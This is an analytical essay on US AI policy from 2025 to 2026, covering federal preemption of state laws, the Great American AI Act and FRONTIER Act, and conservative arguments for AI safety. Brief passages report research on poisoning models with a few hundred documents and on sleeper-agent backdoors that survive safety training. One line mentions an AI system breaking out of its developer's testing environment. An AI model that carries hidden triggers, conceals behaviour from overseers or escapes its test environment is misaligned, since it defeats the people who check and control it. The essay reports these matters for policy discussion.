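In June the press reported that the White House was considering another exchange, in which technology companies would support several online safety bills and receive some preemption of state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, by Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow, urged everyone to reject it. One of the bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms responsible for preventing harms as vague as "anxiety", and another would make app stores check every user's age. They thought both bills violated the First Amendment. They also expected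 little preemption in return, since Congress might leave most state AI rules in place and add federal ones on top, a result they called "Swiss cheese" preemption.

R Street had wanted preemption for longer than almost any other institute, so its refusal shows how much it cared about the terms. As a free-market institute that objects to regulating speech, it had nothing to gain from swapping one kind of regulation for another. But neither Democrats nor Republicans who shared Marsha Blackburn's worries about children and artists were likely to vote for preemption alone.

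### Federal duties for frontier developers

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The 269-page draft also covers AI education, research computing and layoffs. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, describes it as one of Congress's most ambitious attempts at a federal framework for advanced AI.

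The frontier duties largely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would publish a report with each new model. They would tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with the state laws, notes that the federal definition of an incident does not require actual harm. Developers would therefore have to report stolen model weights even if no one had used them to cause harm, a duty that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day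 counted as a new violation.

The largest addition was a system of independent verification organisations, private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each of the largest developers would have to retain one within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that. The auditors would check compliance and judge whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk enough. Illinois requires annual audits, but its law sets only general standards for the auditors, and developers choose and pay them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI expects this arrangement to reward whichever auditor causes the least trouble. Bullock thinks federal licensing could prevent this, because CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence.

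The draft would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 lacks. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only cursorily.

The draft would make CAISI a permanent agency outside NIST and let it hire experts at salaries above normal government pay. It authorises $100 million a year for the agency, nearly seven times the current $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

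Bullock considers this the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far. His main reason is that if AI soon threatens national security, only the federal government will have the expertise and legal authority to respond, and it can't build either in a few days. The problem was apparent on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials had improvised a licensing system under laws written for other purposes, and Anthropic had no process for contesting the decision.

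The draft had weaknesses on its own terms. It left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. The whole scheme would also depend on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had shown little interest in AI safety.

### The state laws at risk

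States would be barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a company does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after deployment, and laws that apply to everyone would still apply to AI, so the limit was much narrower than the 2025 ban.

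Trahan's office named five state laws that the draft would replace or override. Bullock thinks courts would add others.

| State law | Subject | Probable effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Federal rules replace them; state attorneys general may enforce the federal rules |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Overridden, with federal transparency duties only for frontier developers |
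| California SB 942 | Marking of AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly overridden; NIST writes voluntary standards |
| Texas AI law of 2025 | Bans on developing AI for certain harmful purposes | Almost certainly overridden, in Bullock's view |
| Colorado SB 189 | The milder successor to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Almost certainly overridden, in Bullock's view |
| Child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Duties on companies that operate chatbots | Uncertain |
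| Product liability, civil rights, privacy and other general laws | Everyone, including AI companies | Preserved |

The uncertainty comes from the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal law uses to override state law. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where it held that California's ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Idaho's law places its duties on companies that operate chatbots, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum reached a similar conclusion and warned that many state laws don't separate development from deployment.

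Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. As models become more dangerous, states might adopt stronger rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the draft would prevent them. He therefore judged it "net-negative" as written, even though he admired the federal half. The three-year limit offers some protection, but companies would certainly ask Congress to extend it, as Congress had extended the 1998 ban on internet access taxes.

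### OpenAI's blueprint

Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would work out the rules first, then Congress would adopt them nationwide and stop states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI would leave youth protection, energy and education to the states. As written, its proposal would preempt less state law than the draft, because it would limit states only on frontier safety risks, whereas the draft would limit them on model development in general.

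OpenAI's proposal was stricter than the draft in that it required the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release, once CAISI was ready. It was weaker in that CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release.

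Khan, of the Institute for Security + Technology, a technology and national security think tank, went through OpenAI's text clause by clause. Her main objection was that Congress can cancel state laws the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. For a while, the state rules would be gone and parts of the federal system would not yet work. Khan also noted that an understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, so the weaker the agency was, the less the compulsory evaluation would bind companies. She thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

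The timing objection also applies to the Great American AI Act, but less strongly. California's reporting rules are already in effect, and Congress could copy them without waiting for new science. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027, the federal audits would have been due by the start of 2028, provided CAISI had licensed any auditors by then. The main risk was that an underfunded CAISI would spend most of the three years preparing while states could do nothing.

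### Opposition to the draft

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House remained sceptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies. Some Democrats were willing to compromise now, while others wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", and Bullock asked which existing bill did.

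The centre-left Third Way complains that rules are made and scrapped by executive order. This is a good argument for a statute, which the next president could not simply revoke, but it doesn't establish how many state laws Democrats should give up to get one.

The most aggressive campaign came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which is linked to the Public First network of super PACs. ARI had not objected to preemption in principle the year before, but it now ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the preemption clause and tied it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. This account comes from a critic, the policy writer Anton Leicht, who adds that the campaign left out the draft's safety provisions.

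ARI's more practical reason for defending state laws was that it expected states to deal with emerging risks much sooner than Congress would. The record so far supports this. Three states had passed frontier laws in under a year, while Congress had passed none. If that pattern continued, a three-year limit on the states would do more harm than it appeared to, because it would stop the only legislatures producing such laws. But this is an argument for narrowing the preemption clause, and voters could not learn from the advertisements that the draft would also require developers to undergo audits.

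### Leicht's argument against the safety coalition

In *The Flood*, an essay published a month after the draft, Leicht argued that the safety movement had trapped itself. He accepted that state laws were strong and that a better bargain might come along. But he argued that the draft offered real gains, and that prominent safety groups had treated preemption as unacceptable without weighing what they would get in return.

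He attributed this to two decisions by the groups. They wanted to defeat early deals and wait for better ones, because they believed that growing public concern about AI and activity in the states would strengthen their position. They had also joined a very broad alliance against the 2025 ban, with trade unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. That alliance was good at blocking proposals, but most of its members, he wrote, would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models.

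Leicht conceded that the draft probably had no chance of passing. He was more concerned that the next politician who wanted to combine strict safety rules with, for example, light regulation of everything else would remember what happened to Trahan. He also connected the episode to the fortunes that AI companies' employees will have to spend on politics once the companies list their shares. He expected only a few advocacy groups to be ready to take that money, and because those groups share one strategy, it would all fund the same approach. Large, visible spending also attracts opponents. Leicht's example was a Democratic primary in New York, where super PACs spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who lost to the favourite. Leicht called for many more safety groups with different politics, so that Republicans, moderates and left-wing populists could each hear the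 case from people they trusted.

In 2025 each opponent of the ban could oppose it for its own reasons, because one vote saved all the state laws. The Great American AI Act would have forced them to choose among those laws. Safety groups would have exchanged SB 53 for something stronger. Child safety groups would have risked their chatbot laws and received nothing in return, because the draft contained no child safety provisions. Unions would have gained 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, which is useful but modest. A safety group that accepted this bargain would have given up its allies' laws to advance its own priorities, and it would need those allies the next time someone proposed a ban.

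Leicht's claim that the allies could never accept preemption is too strong. Bullock thinks that if the draft clearly overrode only the three state frontier laws, an overwhelming majority of the safety community, and probably child safety advocates too, would support it or stay neutral. Bullock wants that outcome, but the prediction is plausible because a child safety group has little reason to fight over incident reports from frontier developers. On this view, the allies objected to losing their own laws, and better drafting could remove most of that objection.

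The New York primary is weak evidence about the effect of money, since the favourite usually wins. It is also unclear whether more groups would protect the movement from attack. When David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025, he attacked many organisations at once for sharing donors. New groups financed by employees of the same two or three AI companies would invite the same charge, whatever their politics. There was also slightly more variety than Leicht acknowledged, because Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies had joined a conservative campaign for tougher AI rules that March. Adding organisations could make a deal harder to reach, since a sponsor would have to satisfy each of them. These objections don't affect Leicht's best point, that a politician who wants safety rules but doesn't share the coalition's other views currently has few organised supporters.

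### A narrower bill

Despite the opposition, the same six members introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that comments from researchers, experts and civil society advocates had produced a better bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had defended the June draft mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, also cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

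The new preemption clause is close to what Bullock had asked for. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Laws protecting minors and rules on how companies and individuals use AI would survive. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing duties would survive, although the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The summary mentions no expiry date, so states might lose less power, but for longer.

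Unlike the June draft, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days, renewable, on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so it would be harder for them to improvise an order like the one against Fable 5.

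Safety advocates also lost some things. The summary includes no whistleblower protection and no money for CAISI, whose role in licensing auditors passes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Auditors would continually judge whether precautions were adequate only at developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Smaller developers, down to $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would have an annual check that they were complying with the law.

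These changes give some support to the groups' decision to refuse the first offer, because within two months the proposal had a narrower limit on the states and a stronger federal power. They don't prove that advertisements against Trahan were necessary, since Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum had raised the problem of preemption through ordinary analysis, and discussion drafts are meant to attract such comments. The bill was also introduced with no sponsors beyond the original six, which is consistent with Leicht's worry that other members had decided to keep away.

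The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

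After the November elections, Cato's Juan Londoño suggested a smaller bargain in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026). He wrote that many members of the incoming Congress want strict AI regulation, but their bills would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch. He saw this as an opening for modest rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. The veto does make a strict law unlikely before 2029. But a light one would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats who want stricter rules, so Londoño's proposal faces the same problem Obernolte and Trahan faced.

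As of early December 2026, neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law, and the sponsors had apparently introduced only the frontier part of the June draft. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

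## Conservative and centre-right arguments for AI safety

Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Republicans, and by 2026 they could draw on conservative and centre-right arguments for such a bill. Writers in these camps had defended safeguards on frontier AI as a way to stop Chinese spies, survive an arms race, protect power grids and hospitals, or preserve human dignity. They all accepted some of what safety researchers had been saying since 2014, but most played down the possibility of an American company's model escaping control without any enemy's help.

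### Espionage and sabotage

Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, which is allied with President Trump. In April 2026 he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) started from the premise that China lacks the chips, capital and talent to catch up honestly. China's best models trail America's by about seven months, and he thought theft kept the gap so steady.

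He described three methods. The first is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic had traced 16 million such exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The second is theft of a model's weights, which gives spies all of the model's capabilities without the cost of training it. The third is poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. Researchers had done this to a model with 13 billion parameters using only 250 documents, and larger models did not need more.

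Mahmood's remedies resemble those of the safety movement. He suggested that Congress protect employees who report security weaknesses, and let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) set minimum security standards for every large developer. The standards could require developers to report attempted break-ins by foreign states. An existing law had required the department to write such standards, but it set no deadline and covered only military contractors. Compulsory standards would go further than California's SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they protect their model weights but sets no minimum for that protection.

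Mahmood also used safety research to warn that Beijing could plant a "sleeper agent" in an American model. He cited experiments in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave when they met a trigger, and found that safety training sometimes taught the models to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. Safety researchers worry about this result because a model might acquire hidden aims by accident. Mahmood applied the same finding to sabotage by a foreign government, which is easier for a committee on China to act against.

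The argument has two weaknesses. First, securing a model against theft doesn't prevent the model itself from harming the public. Second, Mahmood counted Chinese-educated researchers, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, as a security risk because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. That figure shows where people studied, not how many have spied, and a policy based on it could drive away people whose talent Mahmood considers one of America's advantages.

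### Beall's two races

Mark Beall kept much more of the original worry. Beall is president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Appearing before the same House committee on 25 June 2025, Beall (2025) argued in his written statement that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, and America should win it through faster construction, wider adoption and deregulation. The other, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation", was the race towards superintelligence. He argued that this race "cannot be won – only survived", because any country that built superintelligence under present conditions might cause an existential crisis. He concluded that America should compete hard with China in everything else but be open to narrow talks on superintelligence,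 and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

Beall was more cautious in his spoken remarks than in his written statement. According to the transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), his opening remarks mentioned a "crisis" without calling it existential, replaced the treaty with a possible "discussion" with China, and left out the line about survival. He also made a request that was not in the written statement, asking for a classified government programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. Testing was probably easier to propose to this committee than a treaty with Beijing.

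He also made a conservative argument for acting early. Loose oversight of nuclear power, he said, had led to an accident and then to such heavy regulation that the country lost much of the industry. He argued that modest federal rules now could prevent the same overreaction in AI. Asked about state laws, he said Congress would ideally set federal guardrails and override the states. Safety writers were pleased with him. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a newsletter post on the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Beall "doesn't miss".

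The two races are hard to separate because the companies competing with China for customers and military contracts are also the ones that might build superintelligence, using the same chips and often the same models. Deregulation meant to help them beat China would therefore also speed up the race to superintelligence. Beall needed a way to tell when ordinary progress was becoming dangerous, and a testing programme might provide one. He did not explain how officials would stop a company if the tests went badly.

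### Atkinson at the roundtable

Robert Atkinson of ITIF, who had mocked fears of killer AI ten years earlier, joined Beall at a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April 2026, the day Mahmood testified. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced on Rep. Dave Min's website, quotes Atkinson telling members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he added that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research", because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. Beall warned that America could lose its lead if Congress ignored the main security problems.

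The two men disagreed about the danger but agreed that research was needed, as ITIF and its opponents had in 2016. Their priorities were still far apart. Atkinson (2026), in *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, does not mention safety research in the summary of his remarks. He was more worried that public fear would slow adoption. He said that if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than forecast, the economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045, which matches twenty years of compounding (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). He noted that 42 percent of Americans expected AI to bring more drawbacks than benefits, and he agreed with the 88 percent of people in China who expected the opposite.

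Atkinson's figures are a fair reminder that delay has a cost. Crane's question remains open, though, because a forecast of growth to 2045 assumes that no disaster happens first. Public enthusiasm for AI in China doesn't show that the technology is safe, either.

### A common plan from two administrations

On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, respectively. Ball was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, which reproduced the opening as *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026). They said that AI could barely write coherent paragraphs when Biden took office but now outscored human experts on many tests. They expected AI to help design its own successors, and feared that a "distracted and sclerotic" government would be overwhelmed.

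Their two main proposals, as summarised by AI Law Wiki (2026), were tighter export controls on advanced chips and compulsory safety audits of frontier developers. Export controls were Buchanan's best-known policy from the Biden years. The audit proposal had come more recently from safety researchers, some of whom had written *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) with Ball that January. The paper defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to information the company doesn't publish. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a short examination of one system to continuous checks that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

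Ball had been moving towards this for some time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie paper written before he joined the White House, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. This approach avoids one of Ball's old objections to SB 1047, that it regulated models, and spares small companies and the ordinary businesses that use AI.

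The article angered some of Ball's former allies. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a newsletter post from the right, called it a request for regulatory capture, the use of rules to protect established companies. The post argued that large laboratories could easily afford audits but a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin could not. It added that nearly everyone qualified to audit frontier models works for the companies that build them or for institutes those companies fund. It also noted that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, whose Mythos model provided much of the article's evidence of danger.

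The point about small companies is weak, because Ball wanted rules for large developers, and seven engineers are very unlikely to have the money to train a frontier model. The shortage of independent auditors is a real problem, and government licensing can't create more of them. A commentary on the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026) replied that compulsory audits would create a market and attract engineers to the profession. That may happen in time, but the first auditors would still come largely from the industry. The article disclosed Buchanan's role. Readers have reason to check its claims about Mythos elsewhere, but the administration had also taken the model's abilities seriously, even though it was quarrelling with Anthropic.

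### Religion and human dignity

Religious conservatives instead start by asking what AI will do to people even if it works as intended. By mid-2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) had set up a Council on AI Ethics, made up mostly of social conservatives. Its model was President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which debated cloning and stem cell research. AEI's M. Anthony Mills had initially proposed a presidential council on AI, but the White House never created one.

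Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* describes the council's founding document. The document relies on what the bioethicist Leon Kass called the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are a worthy starting point for moral reasoning. On this view, widespread unease about AI is a reason to ask what the technology does to human meaning and purpose. The council declined to discuss jobs, bias or the choice between speed and safety, and recommended no regulation. The Compact article argues that the same reasoning could support limits on AI development and even a ban on superintelligence, much as Kass's argument had influenced the attempt to ban human cloning.

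Repugnance alone is a poor guide to policy. Many people once felt it towards organ transplants and test-tube babies, and an official could not use it to decide which models to test or what to test them for. But the council, unlike Mahmood, Ball and Buchanan, addressed the possibility that a perfectly secure and obedient AI could still make human life worse. Some conservatives go further. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, in the traditionalist magazine Chronicles, complained that hardly anyone in the debate had defended letting private companies build such systems at all.

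Pope Leo XIV had drawn more attention to this argument with his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. But Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'* found the response on the American right more muted than some had expected.

| Author | Safety claim kept | Played down or left out | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood | Models can hide dangerous behaviour; stolen weights are dangerous | Harm from a model that no enemy has touched | Chinese espionage and sabotage |
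| Beall | People could lose control of superintelligence | A general slowdown | Commercial and military rivalry with China |
| Ball and Buchanan | Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and outsiders should check developers | Limits on how capable AI may become | Competition with authoritarian states; agreement between parties |
| AEI's council | Society may have good reason to limit AI | Technical safety and all regulation | Human meaning and religious thought |

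Federalism plays almost no part in these arguments, though it was one of Heritage's main reasons for opposing the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Beall, Mahmood, Ball and Buchanan all wanted the federal government to act, because espionage, chips and weapons are federal responsibilities.

### Government testing from Biden to Trump

The right adopted government testing of frontier models more readily than any other measure safety researchers proposed. Researchers wanted outsiders to look for dangerous abilities because a company selling a model has reasons not to search thoroughly. Biden's AI Safety Institute began testing models by agreement with the companies, and in June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute going as CAISI.

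The AI Action Plan followed in July, under the names of Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Mounk calls Ball its "primary staff drafter" in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Most of the plan was about building data centres, exporting American AI and removing regulation. But it also directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It called for research on understanding and controlling AI, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen their orders and customers. The screening was another idea that Biden's order and RAND's Jeff Alstott had already put forward.

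The purpose of testing changed between Biden's order and the Action Plan. Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control. The Action Plan treated control mainly as a matter of reliability, since the armed forces can't depend on systems they don't understand. It also had CAISI examine Chinese models for censorship and security flaws, and in September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek. Conservatives who distrusted the word "safety" could support an office that exposed Chinese propaganda, even though it had kept many of its staff and methods.

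Beall's testimony probably did not put testing into the plan. He asked for it three weeks after Lutnick had announced CAISI's new role, and Anthropic's Jack Clark made a similar request at the same hearing. A better explanation is that the office already existed and had agreements with companies, and that a drafter inside the White House was sympathetic. Ball's move from the Mercatus Center into government probably gave him more influence than any of his publications did, though his superiors had to accept what he wrote.

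The administration gave CAISI many assignments but little funding. Mahmood counted at least 21 assignments in the Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement, for an office with 20 to 30 full-time staff. The office had received $30 million since 2023, about an eleventh of the funding for its British equivalent. Mahmood suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. The June draft of the Great American AI Act used the top of that range, but $100 million is a round number that its drafters could have chosen without his suggestion.

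Testing became more contentious in 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns (the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June opens with a statement that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). House Republicans' policy staff explained the order to members as a response to AI that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help (House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

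The export-control order against Anthropic came ten days later and covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that both models went offline worldwide for 18 days. Ball concluded that voluntary testing had become a compulsory approval system with no published standard for passing. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he proposed instead that government-certified auditors check each laboratory against its own safety framework. Ball had come to see written rules as a way to restrain officials as well as companies, a familiar conservative argument for the rule of law that may persuade people who care little about runaway AI.

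### Persuasion and funding

Critics of the safety movement suspect that money explains why some conservatives now sound like safety researchers. At the 2025 hearing, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about conflicts of interest because several members of Anthropic's team had worked for Open Philanthropy or the Biden administration. Safety donors had been looking for allies on the right.

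The dates count against the simplest version of this theory in Ball's case. He argued for rules on large AI developers in the Carnegie paper before he joined the Foundation for American Innovation, so his new employer can't have bought that conclusion. According to Compact, he still said he opposed "literally almost all AI regulation". He had changed his mind mostly about which measures were tolerable. Donors may have helped him reach a larger audience, but he seems to have persuaded himself as AI improved.

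The evidence is weaker for Beall and Mahmood. Beall works for an advocacy group, and such groups naturally hire people who share their aims. The America First Policy Institute doesn't name the donors to its AI initiative, so outsiders can't rule out that they include a safety funder or an AI company.

Money may have had more effect indirectly. Beall's estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled in a year came from a study by the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Mahmood's section on poisoned models relies heavily on a report from the same institute, a Coefficient Giving grantee. Mahmood also cited Gladstone AI, a company that Beall co-founded. A donor can thus influence conservative testimony by paying for research on a neglected subject, without funding any conservatives. Here persuasion depended on money, so the two can't be fully separated as explanations.

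Ball has another explanation, that the ideas suit the right. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, he said that AI "doomers" were more at home on the right than on the left. He argued that progressive critics dislike technology companies too much to believe those companies are about to build anything so powerful. This describes the AI Now Institute fairly well, but not the Democrats who wrote the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

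Events probably changed more minds in the administration than any of these writers did. But Mythos convinced officials mainly of the danger of cyberattacks, which they could accept without accepting the rest of the safety movement's case.

### Caution during a race

In 2025 Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, raised the main objection with Beall's fellow witnesses. He said safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values" and asked whether too much safety could make the US lose the race with China. Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars, and that trustworthy AI would sell too. Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said he worried more about going too slowly and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

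Clark's answer works for defects that customers notice, but it is less convincing for a danger to people other than the customer, such as a model that helps someone make a virus, because a buyer may not pay more to prevent it. Beall had a better reply. He said a country's speed matters relative to its rival's, so America can take some care if it also slows China down, chiefly by denying it chips.

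Mahmood's estimate of a seven-month lead gives a rough idea of how much time America has for safety measures. The 30-day review in Trump's order would use about a seventh of that lead if all work stopped during it, and much less in practice, because a company can develop its next model while officials examine the last one. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would use nearly all of it. The race is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak objection to tests, audits and better security. Some of these measures, such as guarding model weights, would help America stay ahead.

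Free-market critics doubt that export controls can preserve the lead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the controls fail to achieve their aims and do serious unintended damage, and that models anyone can download help spread defensive tools. It would rely on companies that provide access to models to detect and stop abuse. That can work while a company runs the model on its own computers, but no company can watch what people do with downloaded weights. Beall had raised this problem at the hearing, when he asked how capable a model must be before publishing its weights becomes unacceptable. Others on the right would rely on the courts. Bolt's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) favours using existing tort law to hold AI companies accountable.

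Talk of a race has nonetheless made some kinds of caution harder to propose. Beall used softer language about a treaty in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. At the same hearing Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, which is an argument for building it as fast as possible. Trump may be less attached to this view than Congress. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be the most dovish president on China for some time, which would leave more room for the narrow talks Beall wanted.

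## The proposed ban on superintelligence and the think tanks' replies

Conservatives who accepted part of the case for AI safety mostly asked for tests, audits and better security. The most drastic federal proposal came from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently because it might escape human control, though progressive researchers had been among the sharpest critics of such fears in 2023.

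### The distraction argument

The criticism in 2023 was a response to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause and to the statement on extinction that the heads of leading AI companies signed two months later. The AI Now Institute and scholars who shared its outlook replied that lawmakers had little attention to give AI and were about to give it to the wrong problem. Biased hiring software, badly paid data workers and a few companies' control of computing already existed, they said, whereas extinction was speculation. They also suspected the companies' motives, arguing that a firm that warns its product could end the world is advertising the product's power and may get rules that only a rich firm can afford to follow.

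People who were not opposed to technology companies had made the first half of this argument earlier. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Facebook's Yann LeCun complained that takeover stories "distract from the more mundane but far more likely risks". The AI ethicist Abhishek Gupta made a practical complaint in 2023, reported in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, that open letters often use up attention without changing anything. People were still making the argument in September 2026, when Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that those who blindly believe the advocates will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

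Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether fear of extinction crowds out the public's other worries about AI. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about an AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

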